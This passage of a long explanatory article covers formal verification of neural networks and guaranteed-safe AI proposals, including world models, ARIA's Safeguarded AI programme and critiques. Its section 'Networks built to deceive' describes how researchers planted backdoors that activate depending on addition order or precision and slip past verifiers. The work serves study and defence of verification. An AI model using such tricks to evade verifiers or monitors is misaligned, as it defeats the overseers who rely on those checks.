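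Neural networks consist mostly of long sums, and because of rounding, the order of addition can affect their outputs. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't make it practically sound, because it only makes the bounds on the exact-arithmetic output more accurate.

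Many fast verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. This guarantees theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues proved that the bounds also hold for the deployed program if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. But if the program might add in any order, there are always sums for which the interval misses a possible output.

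For example, suppose the verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right. Every intermediate result is exact, so the verifier's interval contains only 2. If the deployed program starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the 1s, it loses both to rounding and returns 0.

Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably find the lowest possible output, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. They also show that two more refined bounding methods, which track linear relationships between quantities, have the same weakness.

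### Networks built to deceive

Jia and Rinard (2021) had already attacked verifiers through floating-point arithmetic, but their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed program use different precision. Szász and colleagues extended the idea to the order in which numbers are added. They started with a network that reads handwritten digits and added a few units that compute sums like the ones above. One result leaves the network behaving normally, and another activates a backdoor that changes its predictions. The trigger is the machine that runs the network, so the backdoor affects nearly every input.

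The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% when the backdoor was active. One network switched between these two accuracies when the number of images processed together changed from 1 to 10, on the same graphics processor and library.

Szász and colleagues tested the same eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. None was practically sound:

- Every verifier missed a backdoor that depends on precision. A verifier running in 64-bit arithmetic certified a network that misclassifies almost everything in 32-bit arithmetic.
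- Every verifier detected the easiest backdoor based on the order of addition, because the interval for the usual order happens to include the dangerous value.
- Four of the eight missed a harder one. Szász and colleagues attribute the other four's success to luck, such as slightly wider intervals.
- Every verifier missed the hardest one, in which only a few unusual orders activate the backdoor.

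The hardest backdoor never became active in any of the eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size tested. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, because listing every order of operations that a complex system might use is very difficult. That is reasonable for a verifier that promises certainty, but this result is less alarming than the others, because a network that fails only under conditions nobody has observed is a smaller practical problem than one that fails when someone changes the batch size.

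### How often rounding matters without an adversary

All of these networks contained components designed to exploit rounding. The best evidence on ordinary networks comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which studies certificates that a network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given one. These certificates use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the lead of the top-scoring class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L·ε, no input within distance ε can change the answer.

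Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that should be free of verifier errors, because they formally verified the program and it computes with exact fractions. Its guarantee still assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

That assumption is false, and Murray found false certificates for three image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic. But these certificates were for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard tests for these networks use values between 0.141 and 0.3. At the standard values, Murray searched near each certified test image for another image that would refute its certificate, and found none for any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, and three networks are a small sample, but rounding errors in these networks seem far too small to overturn a typical certificate.

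Murray made the rounding errors larger by changing the weights of the handwritten-digit network, adding one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the combined effect in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, compared with about 0.0000001 near 1, so the rounding errors become about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates, or 0.25%. After similar changes to the other two networks, Murray refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates. These are minimum figures, because the search is incomplete.

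So for ordinary networks, the implementation gap seems to matter mainly for inputs very close to where the output changes, as in the competition's borderline counterexamples. It becomes a serious problem when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive its verifier. Certifiers that assume exact arithmetic cannot tell these situations apart, because their calculations omit the rounding errors that distinguish them.

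### Closing the implementation gap

The most direct solution is to include the rounding in the proof. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant for the exact network and adds a second term, so that in outline the check becomes

lead > L·ε + D

where D is an upper limit on the effect of rounding, both at the input itself and at every other input within distance ε. Increasing L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical. Murray derives D layer by layer from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and adds conditions that rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

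A verifier can limit the rounding error without finding the worst order of addition. By a standard result in numerical analysis, when a computer adds n numbers in any order and rounds each step to the nearest available number, the total error is at most (n − 1)·u·S, where S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values and u is 2⁻⁵³ for the 64-bit format. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, the error is at most about 6, so the computed result must lie between about −4 and 8. This range includes the 0 that interval arithmetic missed, but it is much wider, so a verifier that uses such limits may fail to certify networks that are safe.

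In Murray's experiments, accounting for rounding error noticeably reduced the number of certified inputs for only one network, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, and measuring that network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and handled a test set of 500,000 inputs. An older tool that also accounts for rounding lost most of its certificates on most of the networks at 32-bit precision because its allowance for its own rounding was too large.

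Another option is to have the machine use fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention. Neighbouring fixed-point numbers are always the same distance apart, so sums are exact unless they overflow. The order of addition then stops mattering, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. An engineer could also make the deployed program and the verifier add in the same fixed order, which Szász and colleagues show is enough for interval bounds. They expect any practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions like these, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

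None of these methods removes the need for a model of the machine. Murray's proofs assume that extremely small numbers are handled in a particular way, but some software replaces them with zero, which requires different constants. The proof assistant Rocq checked the mathematics, but a separate Python program, which nobody has formally verified, issues the certificates. Murray developed the proofs with help from generative AI and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, because a proof assistant cannot check whether these describe the intended system.

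The implementation gap is therefore a form of model error in which the model misdescribes a computer. People designed the computer, a published standard specifies how each basic operation should round, and engineers can restrict the hardware and software until they match the proof. They can therefore close the gap by fully describing a known artefact, though they lose some speed or some certificates. The F1/10 team could cover the reflective surfaces in one hallway, but no standard specifies every surface a car might meet.

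## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals require of a world model?

A guarantee for AI systems in general needs a model of whatever those systems can affect, which may be far more than one stretch of road. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and others, does not claim to have such a model. It names the components a guarantee would need and ranks the ways of building each by how much confidence they would justify.

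### The definition

Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced together by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can use a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over many, and likewise for specifications. Under the same definition, the world model should cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them conservatively.

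A model over-approximates the world, or is conservative, if it allows at least everything that can really happen. Let R be the set of ways in which events can really unfold and M the set that the model allows. If R lies inside M, a proof that everything in M is safe also covers R. For the car on the wet road, a model that allows any deceleration from 4 to 5 m/s² is conservative as long as the brakes never deliver less than 4, but a model with a fixed 5 m/s² is not. The words "if feasible" matter because without conservatism the theorem covers only M, and whether it has any bearing on R depends on the size of the model error.

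The guarantee is supposed to be a number. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, draws a comparison with bridges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview. Engineers can now say that a bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing within ten years, provided that nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. The founding document of a British research programme on the idea, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the version for AI. For every starting condition c in an infinite family of plausible ones,

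P(unsafe outcome | c) ≤ p

An ordinary evaluation covers only a finite list of prompts, while the formula covers the whole family. But P is a probability calculated inside the world model.

### From outputs to outcomes

Some useful specifications need almost no model of the surroundings. For example, a program can inspect a system's outputs to enforce a rule that it may send messages only through certain channels. Dalrymple accepts that conditions on inputs and outputs are enough to define adversarial robustness, such as a digit classifier keeping its answer when pixels change slightly, but says they cannot define "any physical kind of safety".

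Dalrymple and colleagues mostly want input-outcome specifications, which are conditions on what happens after the system acts. To state one, someone has to supply a function W that takes the current situation and the system's output and returns the possible futures.

Some specifications demand more of W than others. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This is sensible for an AI that runs a power grid, since a storm may cause a blackout whatever the AI does. But W then has to predict the grid both with and without the AI, and we can observe only one of these at a time.

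The world model can be incomplete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. It can also be separate from any model the AI uses internally, so nobody has to work out what the AI's weights represent. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to write most of a large world model, and they would like people to be able to read it.

### Six levels of world model

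The paper ranks strategies for obtaining a world model from level 0 to level 5. Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, which specify which quantities influence which others and with what probabilities, and can therefore predict the effects of an action. Here is what each level would mean for the braking car:

| Level | World model | The braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that is explicit; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network trained on recorded driving, in whatever weather the recordings contain |
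| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network that predicts the car's next positions |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written | A generator that proposes many braking models and should give substantial probability to the textbook formula v²/(2a) |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for tyres, brakes and sensors that engineers have read line by line |
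| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | A limit on tyre grip, with a proof that no interaction of rubber, water and asphalt can break it |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing, since in some possible world the road has no grip at all |

Level 0 doesn't meet the definition, which requires an explicit world model. Among the other levels, Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution, a higher one would justify more confidence but may be harder to reach. A level 1 simulator at least gives the verifier something to prove theorems about. The image generators that replaced cameras in the taxiing and braking studies were simulators of this kind, and nobody could tell by inspecting them what assumptions they contained. Dalrymple wanted the British programme to meet what amounts to level 3, where teams of humans would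 have to audit a model before anyone treated it as the ground truth for a certificate.

Level 5 is available only for specifications, such as the digit property, that never mention the surroundings. Any specification about collisions, infections or blackouts needs a lower level.

### Checking a plan instead of a network

A guarantee can rest on a proof about the network itself, like the proofs for the racing car. Dalrymple's original plan included turning a powerful AI model into a network that would be easier to verify. Alternatively, the verifier can check each action the network proposes rather than the network itself.

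Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber describe this arrangement to The Cognitive Revolution as a gate. The AI proposes an action or plan, and the verifier works out its consequences in the world model. The AI may act only if the probability of breaking the specification is below a threshold. Ammann and Goldhaber would like society, not one research team, to decide both the specification and the threshold.

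The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, sketched how this would work for a self-driving car, and Goldhaber called it a good illustration. A black-box network receives eight camera views, a position, a map and a destination, and proposes steering, throttle or braking. The world model explicitly represents the objects around the car and their momentum, and predicts their motion using Newton's laws. The specification limits acceleration and forbids collisions. The verifier simulates the proposed command for a few time steps, and if the result breaks the specification, the car slows down or pulls over.

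For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 22 m ahead, and the network proposes to hold its speed for one more second. The car would then be 12 m from the obstacle. If the world model contains only a dry road, on which the car can stop in 10 m, the verifier approves. If the model allows decelerations as low as 4 m/s², the car might need 12.5 m, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the car brakes immediately, while it still has 22 m to stop.

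The verifier reached both verdicts with a few lines of arithmetic, without analyzing the network. This removes one of the difficulties that limited verified controllers, because the gate needs the same amount of computation whatever the network's size. But the gate must answer in time for every decision, the measured distance must be right, and a safe alternative must always be available. The gate also covers a limited horizon, so a check of the next few seconds won't catch a harm that takes a month to develop. Checking a month-long plan requires a world model that stays accurate enough for a month.

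The verifier does not always have to produce a proof. Dalrymple widened the programme to include probability estimates that are only asymptotically correct, meaning their error shrinks towards zero as the computation continues. Such a method is not sound by the standard used for neural network verifiers, because at any given moment it could approve something it should reject.

Checking plans changes the requirements on the verifier much more than those on the world model. In the example, approval depended entirely on whether the model included wet roads.

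### How much of the world has to be in the model

Labenz mentioned a friend who works on passenger comfort in trains, which depends on how sharply the train accelerates and turns. A comfort specification needs a model of the vehicle and the people inside it. A "no collisions" specification needs a model of everything that could get in the way, including other drivers and pedestrians, and no equations describe their movements reliably enough to certify.

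A designer might avoid this with a rule about the car's own behaviour. Goldhaber discusses the rule that a car should not cross a double yellow line, which can be checked with only a map and the car's position. But sometimes the car should cross the line, for instance to avoid a person in the road, and knowing when requires predicting where the person will be. The simple rule keeps the model small by forbidding some actions that people would want.

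In other cases a narrow specification is very useful. Suppose a machine makes DNA to order, and we want a guarantee that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. DNA has a four-letter alphabet, so there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible sequences of 200 letters. Nobody could test them all, but proving that a program rejects every order that matches an entry on the list is ordinary software verification. An AI could design the sequences, and the proof would not depend on how the AI works. The world model would have to include the claims that the machine makes the sequence it receives, only rarely getting a letter wrong, and that nobody can bypass the check. These are claims about equipment that people designed and can inspect.

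The guarantee covers only what the model covers. It applies to the sequences on the list, so a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass. If the specification were "never makes anything harmful", the model would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a body and how it might spread between people. If it were "nobody obtains a listed pathogen", the model would have to include the customers and every other machine without this check.

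The synthesiser is a good case for guaranteed-safe AI because it has a specification that is worth having and barely depends on the outside world. The car is a harder case, even though its physics is well understood. For a general assistant that advises millions of people, it is unclear what specification would serve the same purpose as the list.

### Three ways to obtain the model

Several co-authors had their own versions of the proposal before writing the joint paper, and these differ mainly in where the world model comes from.

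Tegmark and Omohundro propose what they call provably compliant systems, in which hardware would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The proofs would rest ultimately on physical laws, because even a very intelligent adversary cannot do what physics rules out. This proposal is closest to level 4. For the car, it would mean deriving a lower limit on grip from the properties of rubber, water and asphalt, which would also require knowing what is on the road.

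Bengio proposes that a machine learn a probability distribution over theories of how the world works, given the data, which resembles level 2. The probability that a plan causes harm is the sum, over all theories, of each theory's probability times the probability of harm if that theory is true. If the theory "dry road" has a probability of 0.9 and "wet road" has 0.1, the plan to hold speed for another second has a 10% chance of leading to a crash, which is far above any sensible threshold. Nobody has to choose a single model, but the machine must consider the true theory and give it enough probability to affect the result.

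In Dalrymple's version, which received public funding, AI and human experts would write the models together in a common mathematical language that people can audit. The language would handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability is justified and the guarantee has to hold for a whole set of possibilities. For example, an engineer would write down the range of decelerations from 4 to 5 m/s² without having to estimate how often it rains.

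### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under its director, Dalrymple, who planned three strands of work: a language and platform for world models and proofs, machine learning to build AI that could use them, and applications. Together they would produce a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that models a domain and lets another AI act there only within agreed limits. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

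The plan has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA abandoned the £18 million machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed and put the money into the tools instead. Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought that many of the abilities the programme meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also thought that probably no applicant would succeed.

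ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page as of mid-2026, announces that the planned second phase of projects on physical systems will not go ahead and that the main focus will be cybersecurity. First-phase projects will continue to their scheduled end. ARIA had hoped to show that deploying AI with safeguards was less risky than offering everyone a general chatbot. It had assumed that companies might hold back the most dangerous models, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption wrong. Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became technical adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

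The work so far is mostly groundwork. In mid-2026, ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit. Its page highlights a team, led by the start-up HASH, that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses, and it is developing products with industrial partners. The page mentions no AI system in operation with a quantitative safety guarantee, though the programme could still produce one before it finishes at the end of 2027.

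On the current version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system. A good precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which software with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

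ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because of its urgency and faster feedback, but the choice also makes the world model easier to build. A proof about a firewall mostly has to describe hardware and software that people designed, much like the rounding rules that Murray added to a certificate. The main exception is the attacker, whose possible actions are listed in the threat model. Balancing a real grid would have tested whether a team could model weather, demand and machinery well enough for a guarantee to hold, and the second phase was the most likely place for that test.

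Ammann still hopes to reach such systems later, and lists climate, epidemics and the economy among possible subjects for scientific modelling. Because the causes in these fields are uncertain, the revised thesis suggests checking models for consistency instead of correctness. That would be useful to scientists, but it can't show which model is correct, since models that contradict one another can each be consistent.

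### When proofs become cheap

Dalrymple's bet that AI would soon be good at proofs looks sound, at least for mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one AI agent responding to one prompt.

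Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results are formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* cautions that nobody has independently verified the claims. Still, guaranteed-safe AI needs proofs that require little trust in the AI that wrote them, and formalised proofs meet that need.

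Proofs about machines are a different kind of work, and Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. The suggested alternative is to have AI search for a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. For the braking car, one such certificate is the function

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle and a is the deceleration in the world model. It measures how many metres the car would have to spare if it braked now. If the real deceleration is r, then under full braking h changes at a rate of −v(1 − r/a). When r is at least a, h never falls, so a car that brakes while h is zero or more cannot hit the obstacle. Finding a function like this for a power grid could take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less work.

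On the wet road, a is 5 and r is 4, so h falls by 0.2 m for every metre the car travels. Braking starts 12 m from the obstacle, where h is 2 m, so h is −0.4 m when the car hits it. Rechecking the certificate would find no error, because the checker uses a, not r, which depends only on the road.

Ammann expects that as proof search improves, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Murray's work on rounding already followed this pattern. The programme is therefore funding tools to help people review models and specifications, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and edge cases.

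AI can write both proofs and world models, so the supply of both could grow quickly. But a proof checker can check a proof without any information about the world, and no comparable program exists for models. Someone has to measure whether cars on a particular wet road always brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the measurements will cover only some of the cars, tyres and days for which the guarantee is supposed to hold.

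## Does the lesson carry over to general AI?

If verified networks are a guide, the weakest part of guaranteed-safe AI will be its world model. Critics of the proposals reached a similar conclusion from engineering practice and biology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 position paper, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Proponents have answers to both, and some are good.

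### Dickson's objections

Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that certain internal faults could not occur in its software. The proof did not cover the landing or the chance of a transistor failing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would only lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

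The second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were that simple. Misinformation from a chatbot may be even harder to model, because the chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or a private email, and nobody knows in advance whose mind to model.

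Third, even a perfect model needs a starting state, and nobody can measure the state of a living thing in enough detail. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the point in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone, so people would have to infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty.

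Some commenters replied that nobody had proposed simulating human bodies. The proponents had mentioned much narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, and that an AI chip works only in permitted places.

This reply is half right. The position paper does list those properties, and a proof of any of them needs only a small world model. But its worked examples also include a system that screens DNA and other molecules and rejects anything that could be used to harm human health. That system's world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", the kind Dickson thinks is out of reach. Another example is an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Dickson's objection applies to these examples but largely not to the narrow ones.

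Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, made the more ambitious argument that we already have complete laws for everyday matter. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity correctly predict experiments at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Other commenters objected that nobody can compute everyday events from these laws without many approximations, and that even the freezing of water is too hard to derive without experiments.

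Omohundro's answer is that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, where x is its distance from rest and v its speed. Its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight bounces. This is the same kind of certificate as the function h for the braking car, and it is valid for as long as the spring obeys this law and nobody pushes the weight. The difficulty is that nobody has found a comparable quantity for a person or an economy. Omohundro agrees that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and hopes to constrain it instead.

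Proving that an AI won't harm its surroundings is hard when those surroundings are large, even if they consist entirely of software. One commenter imagined a database server somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. A proof that a program never causes this kind of harm would need a world model containing the code of that server and of everything else the program might contact. Proving that the program itself resists attack is much easier. Omohundro's stated aim of protecting our own infrastructure is closer to this second task.

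### Moving the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Hypothesis tool for testing programs on generated inputs, objects to the structure of the proposal but not to formal verification as such. The talk distinguishes the properties people want, a specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality. Each gap between these is difficult to close, and a world model does not close the last one, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. In Hatfield-Dodds's words, "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds prefers direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing about why it would or wouldn't.

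Moving a problem can still help. For ACAS Xu, people only had to judge some simple assumptions about how aircraft move, and a computer worked out the consequences. One consequence was that the system could turn an aircraft off a safe path and into an intruder coming from behind, which few people would have put on a list of threats. Threat modelling requires people to both judge the assumptions and work out the consequences. It would also have been no more reliable for noticing the reflective surfaces in the F1/10 hallway, since someone has to think of them with either method.

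But this only works if the assumptions are easier to judge than the conclusion. The claim that a DNA synthesiser makes the sequence it receives is much easier to check than the claim that no customer will get hold of a pathogen. If an AI managed investments, however, judging whether a model of the economy was good enough to certify the AI's plans might be no easier than judging the plans themselves.

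### What every method assumes

In response to the objection from complexity, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model yields a weaker guarantee. They also argue that the objection applies to every approach, since any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

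*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) independently supports the idea that models are unavoidable. It starts from the observation that every interactive system needs a model of its world to calculate effective behaviour. This does little to help the proposal, because in autonomous vehicles and many other applications a machine-learned perception system builds the model, and on what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, nobody can assure the model's accuracy.

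Every method relies on assumptions, but tests and proofs rely on different ones. A test with a real car in a real hallway assumes that later hallways will resemble that one, but it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand that some walls reflect laser light. The F1/10 team discovered the reflections by driving the car. Because tests and proofs fail in different circumstances, there is a good case for using both, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a portfolio of methods.

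Writing a model down also makes explicit only what the model contains. The F1/10 team's LiDAR formula leaves out reflections, and a reader has to notice the omission. Once the team knew about the reflections, though, the explicit formula made the mistake easier to find than it would have been in a black-box simulator.

An accurate model is plausibly necessary to guarantee safety, but people can make a system safer without one. For example, a lower speed limit will save lives even if nobody can model a city well enough to prove that a car will never hit a pedestrian. Engineers can estimate how many lives it saves by counting accidents.

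### Does dangerous AI show that accurate models can exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models can exist. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can devise and carry out complicated plans very reliably, and such an AI would presumably need accurate predictions of the world.

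There are several problems with this argument:

- **One path or many.** A plan needs accurate predictions only along the path it takes, while a certificate needs them wherever the verifier gives approval. A driver who knows one road into a city can get there reliably. Someone who certifies routes for other drivers has to know every road they certify.
- **Feedback.** The driver can also look out of the window and correct mistakes. An AI that observes results and adjusts may succeed with a fairly poor model, but a certificate issued in advance can count on such corrections only if the world model describes them.
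- **Goals and side effects.** An AI that reliably builds factories has to predict whether they will work. It does not have to predict what their waste will do to a river, and the safety specification may be about the river.
- **Access.** The accurate model might exist only as weights inside the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

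The first problem is less serious than it looks, because the verifier is allowed to reject any plan it models badly. If its model is accurate about both the goal and the relevant side effects of certain plans, it could safely approve those plans and reject all others. This would limit what the AI can do, and people would be tempted to replace a verifier that rejected most useful plans. The verifier also needs a way to identify where its model is unreliable, and nothing in the racing car's LiDAR model indicated that it was unreliable near a shiny wall.

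The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that accurate models are possible for the things a capable AI does well. It doesn't show that people could obtain a model of everything such an AI might affect.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Some critics claim that no amount of engineering could solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that only narrow AI can be certified to stay safe, not a truly general AI, which therefore keeps modifying itself in open-ended ways.

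The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a standard result from 1953 about properties of what programs do, as distinct from how people write them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to programs that rewrite themselves. Let P be the set of safe behaviours and Φ the rule that turns each program into its next version. The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether applying Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. The theorem assumes that:

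1. the behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the current version, and not on how the code is written;
2. at least one safe program becomes unsafe when Φ rewrites it;
3. a program that never returns any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.

The third assumption isn't essential, since the same proof works if silence is safe and remains safe after rewriting. The assumption looks odd because a chatbot that never answers is harmless.

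The second assumption matters most. If a system installed a new version only after a sound verifier had checked a proof that the version was safe, Φ would never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, and the theorem would not apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not cover suitably restricted rewriting rules, but counts the restriction as a loss of generality, because the system rejects safe improvements that it can't prove safe. This loss is a deliberate part of guaranteed-safe AI.

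The theorem also doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's headline conclusion that persistent safety can be certified only if the system eventually stops changing its behaviour. Even if no single algorithm can handle every program, the safety of a particular program may still be provable. Suppose a program counts as safe if it returns an answer to every input, and Φ adds 2 to every even answer and replaces every odd answer with an endless loop. This satisfies all three assumptions, since a program that always answers 1 is safe and its next version is not. If the first program always answers 0, its later versions always answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version answers every input.

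Another of the paper's theorems is that for any checker that looks at a finite number of a system's responses, there is a system that behaves well exactly where the checker looks and badly elsewhere, and so always passes. This limits what testing can show, but Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way. Neural network verifiers do not, because they can reason from a network's formula. For example, if a network computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), you can see from the formula that it never returns a negative number for any of its infinitely many inputs, without running it.

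In an earlier round of this debate, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, notes that popular summaries presented this as proof that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. If that were right, it would also undermine the established field of formal verification. Omohundro responds to such arguments that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

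These theorems also have little bearing on world models. In Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem, safety is a property of a program's outputs, and the program's surroundings are not included. The theorem describes a limit on provers, and even without that limit, a proof that a car is safe on a dry road would not hold in the rain.

### How a general AI differs from a racing car

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves connect guaranteed-safe AI to verified networks. They write that engineers can sometimes create an adequate world model by hand, and have done so where the surroundings are "known or controllable". They expect these models to reach level 4 or 5, the top two levels of their scale. One of their two citations for self-driving cars is the F1/10 study by Ivanov and colleagues. Those levels seem too high for the F1/10 model, because its simplified car and LiDAR formula do not come from fundamental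 physics and its specification does not hold in every possible world.

The citation is more useful as a warning, because the hand-made model described the hallway fairly well only after people had covered most of the reflective surfaces. Engineers can change a hallway or a data centre to resemble a model, but they can't do that to most of the places a general assistant would affect.

One clear difference is how much of the world matters to the guarantee. The more assumptions a guarantee depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If a proof relies on 100 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the probability that they all hold is about 37%. A specification about harm in general cannot keep the number of assumptions small, as a narrow one can.

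Another difference is that people react to AI, whereas walls do not react to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety assessments. They accept that precise, readable models of people are probably unavailable, and suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This is a good question, particularly for an AI that talks to people, because a person could respond to almost any advice by doing something harmful.

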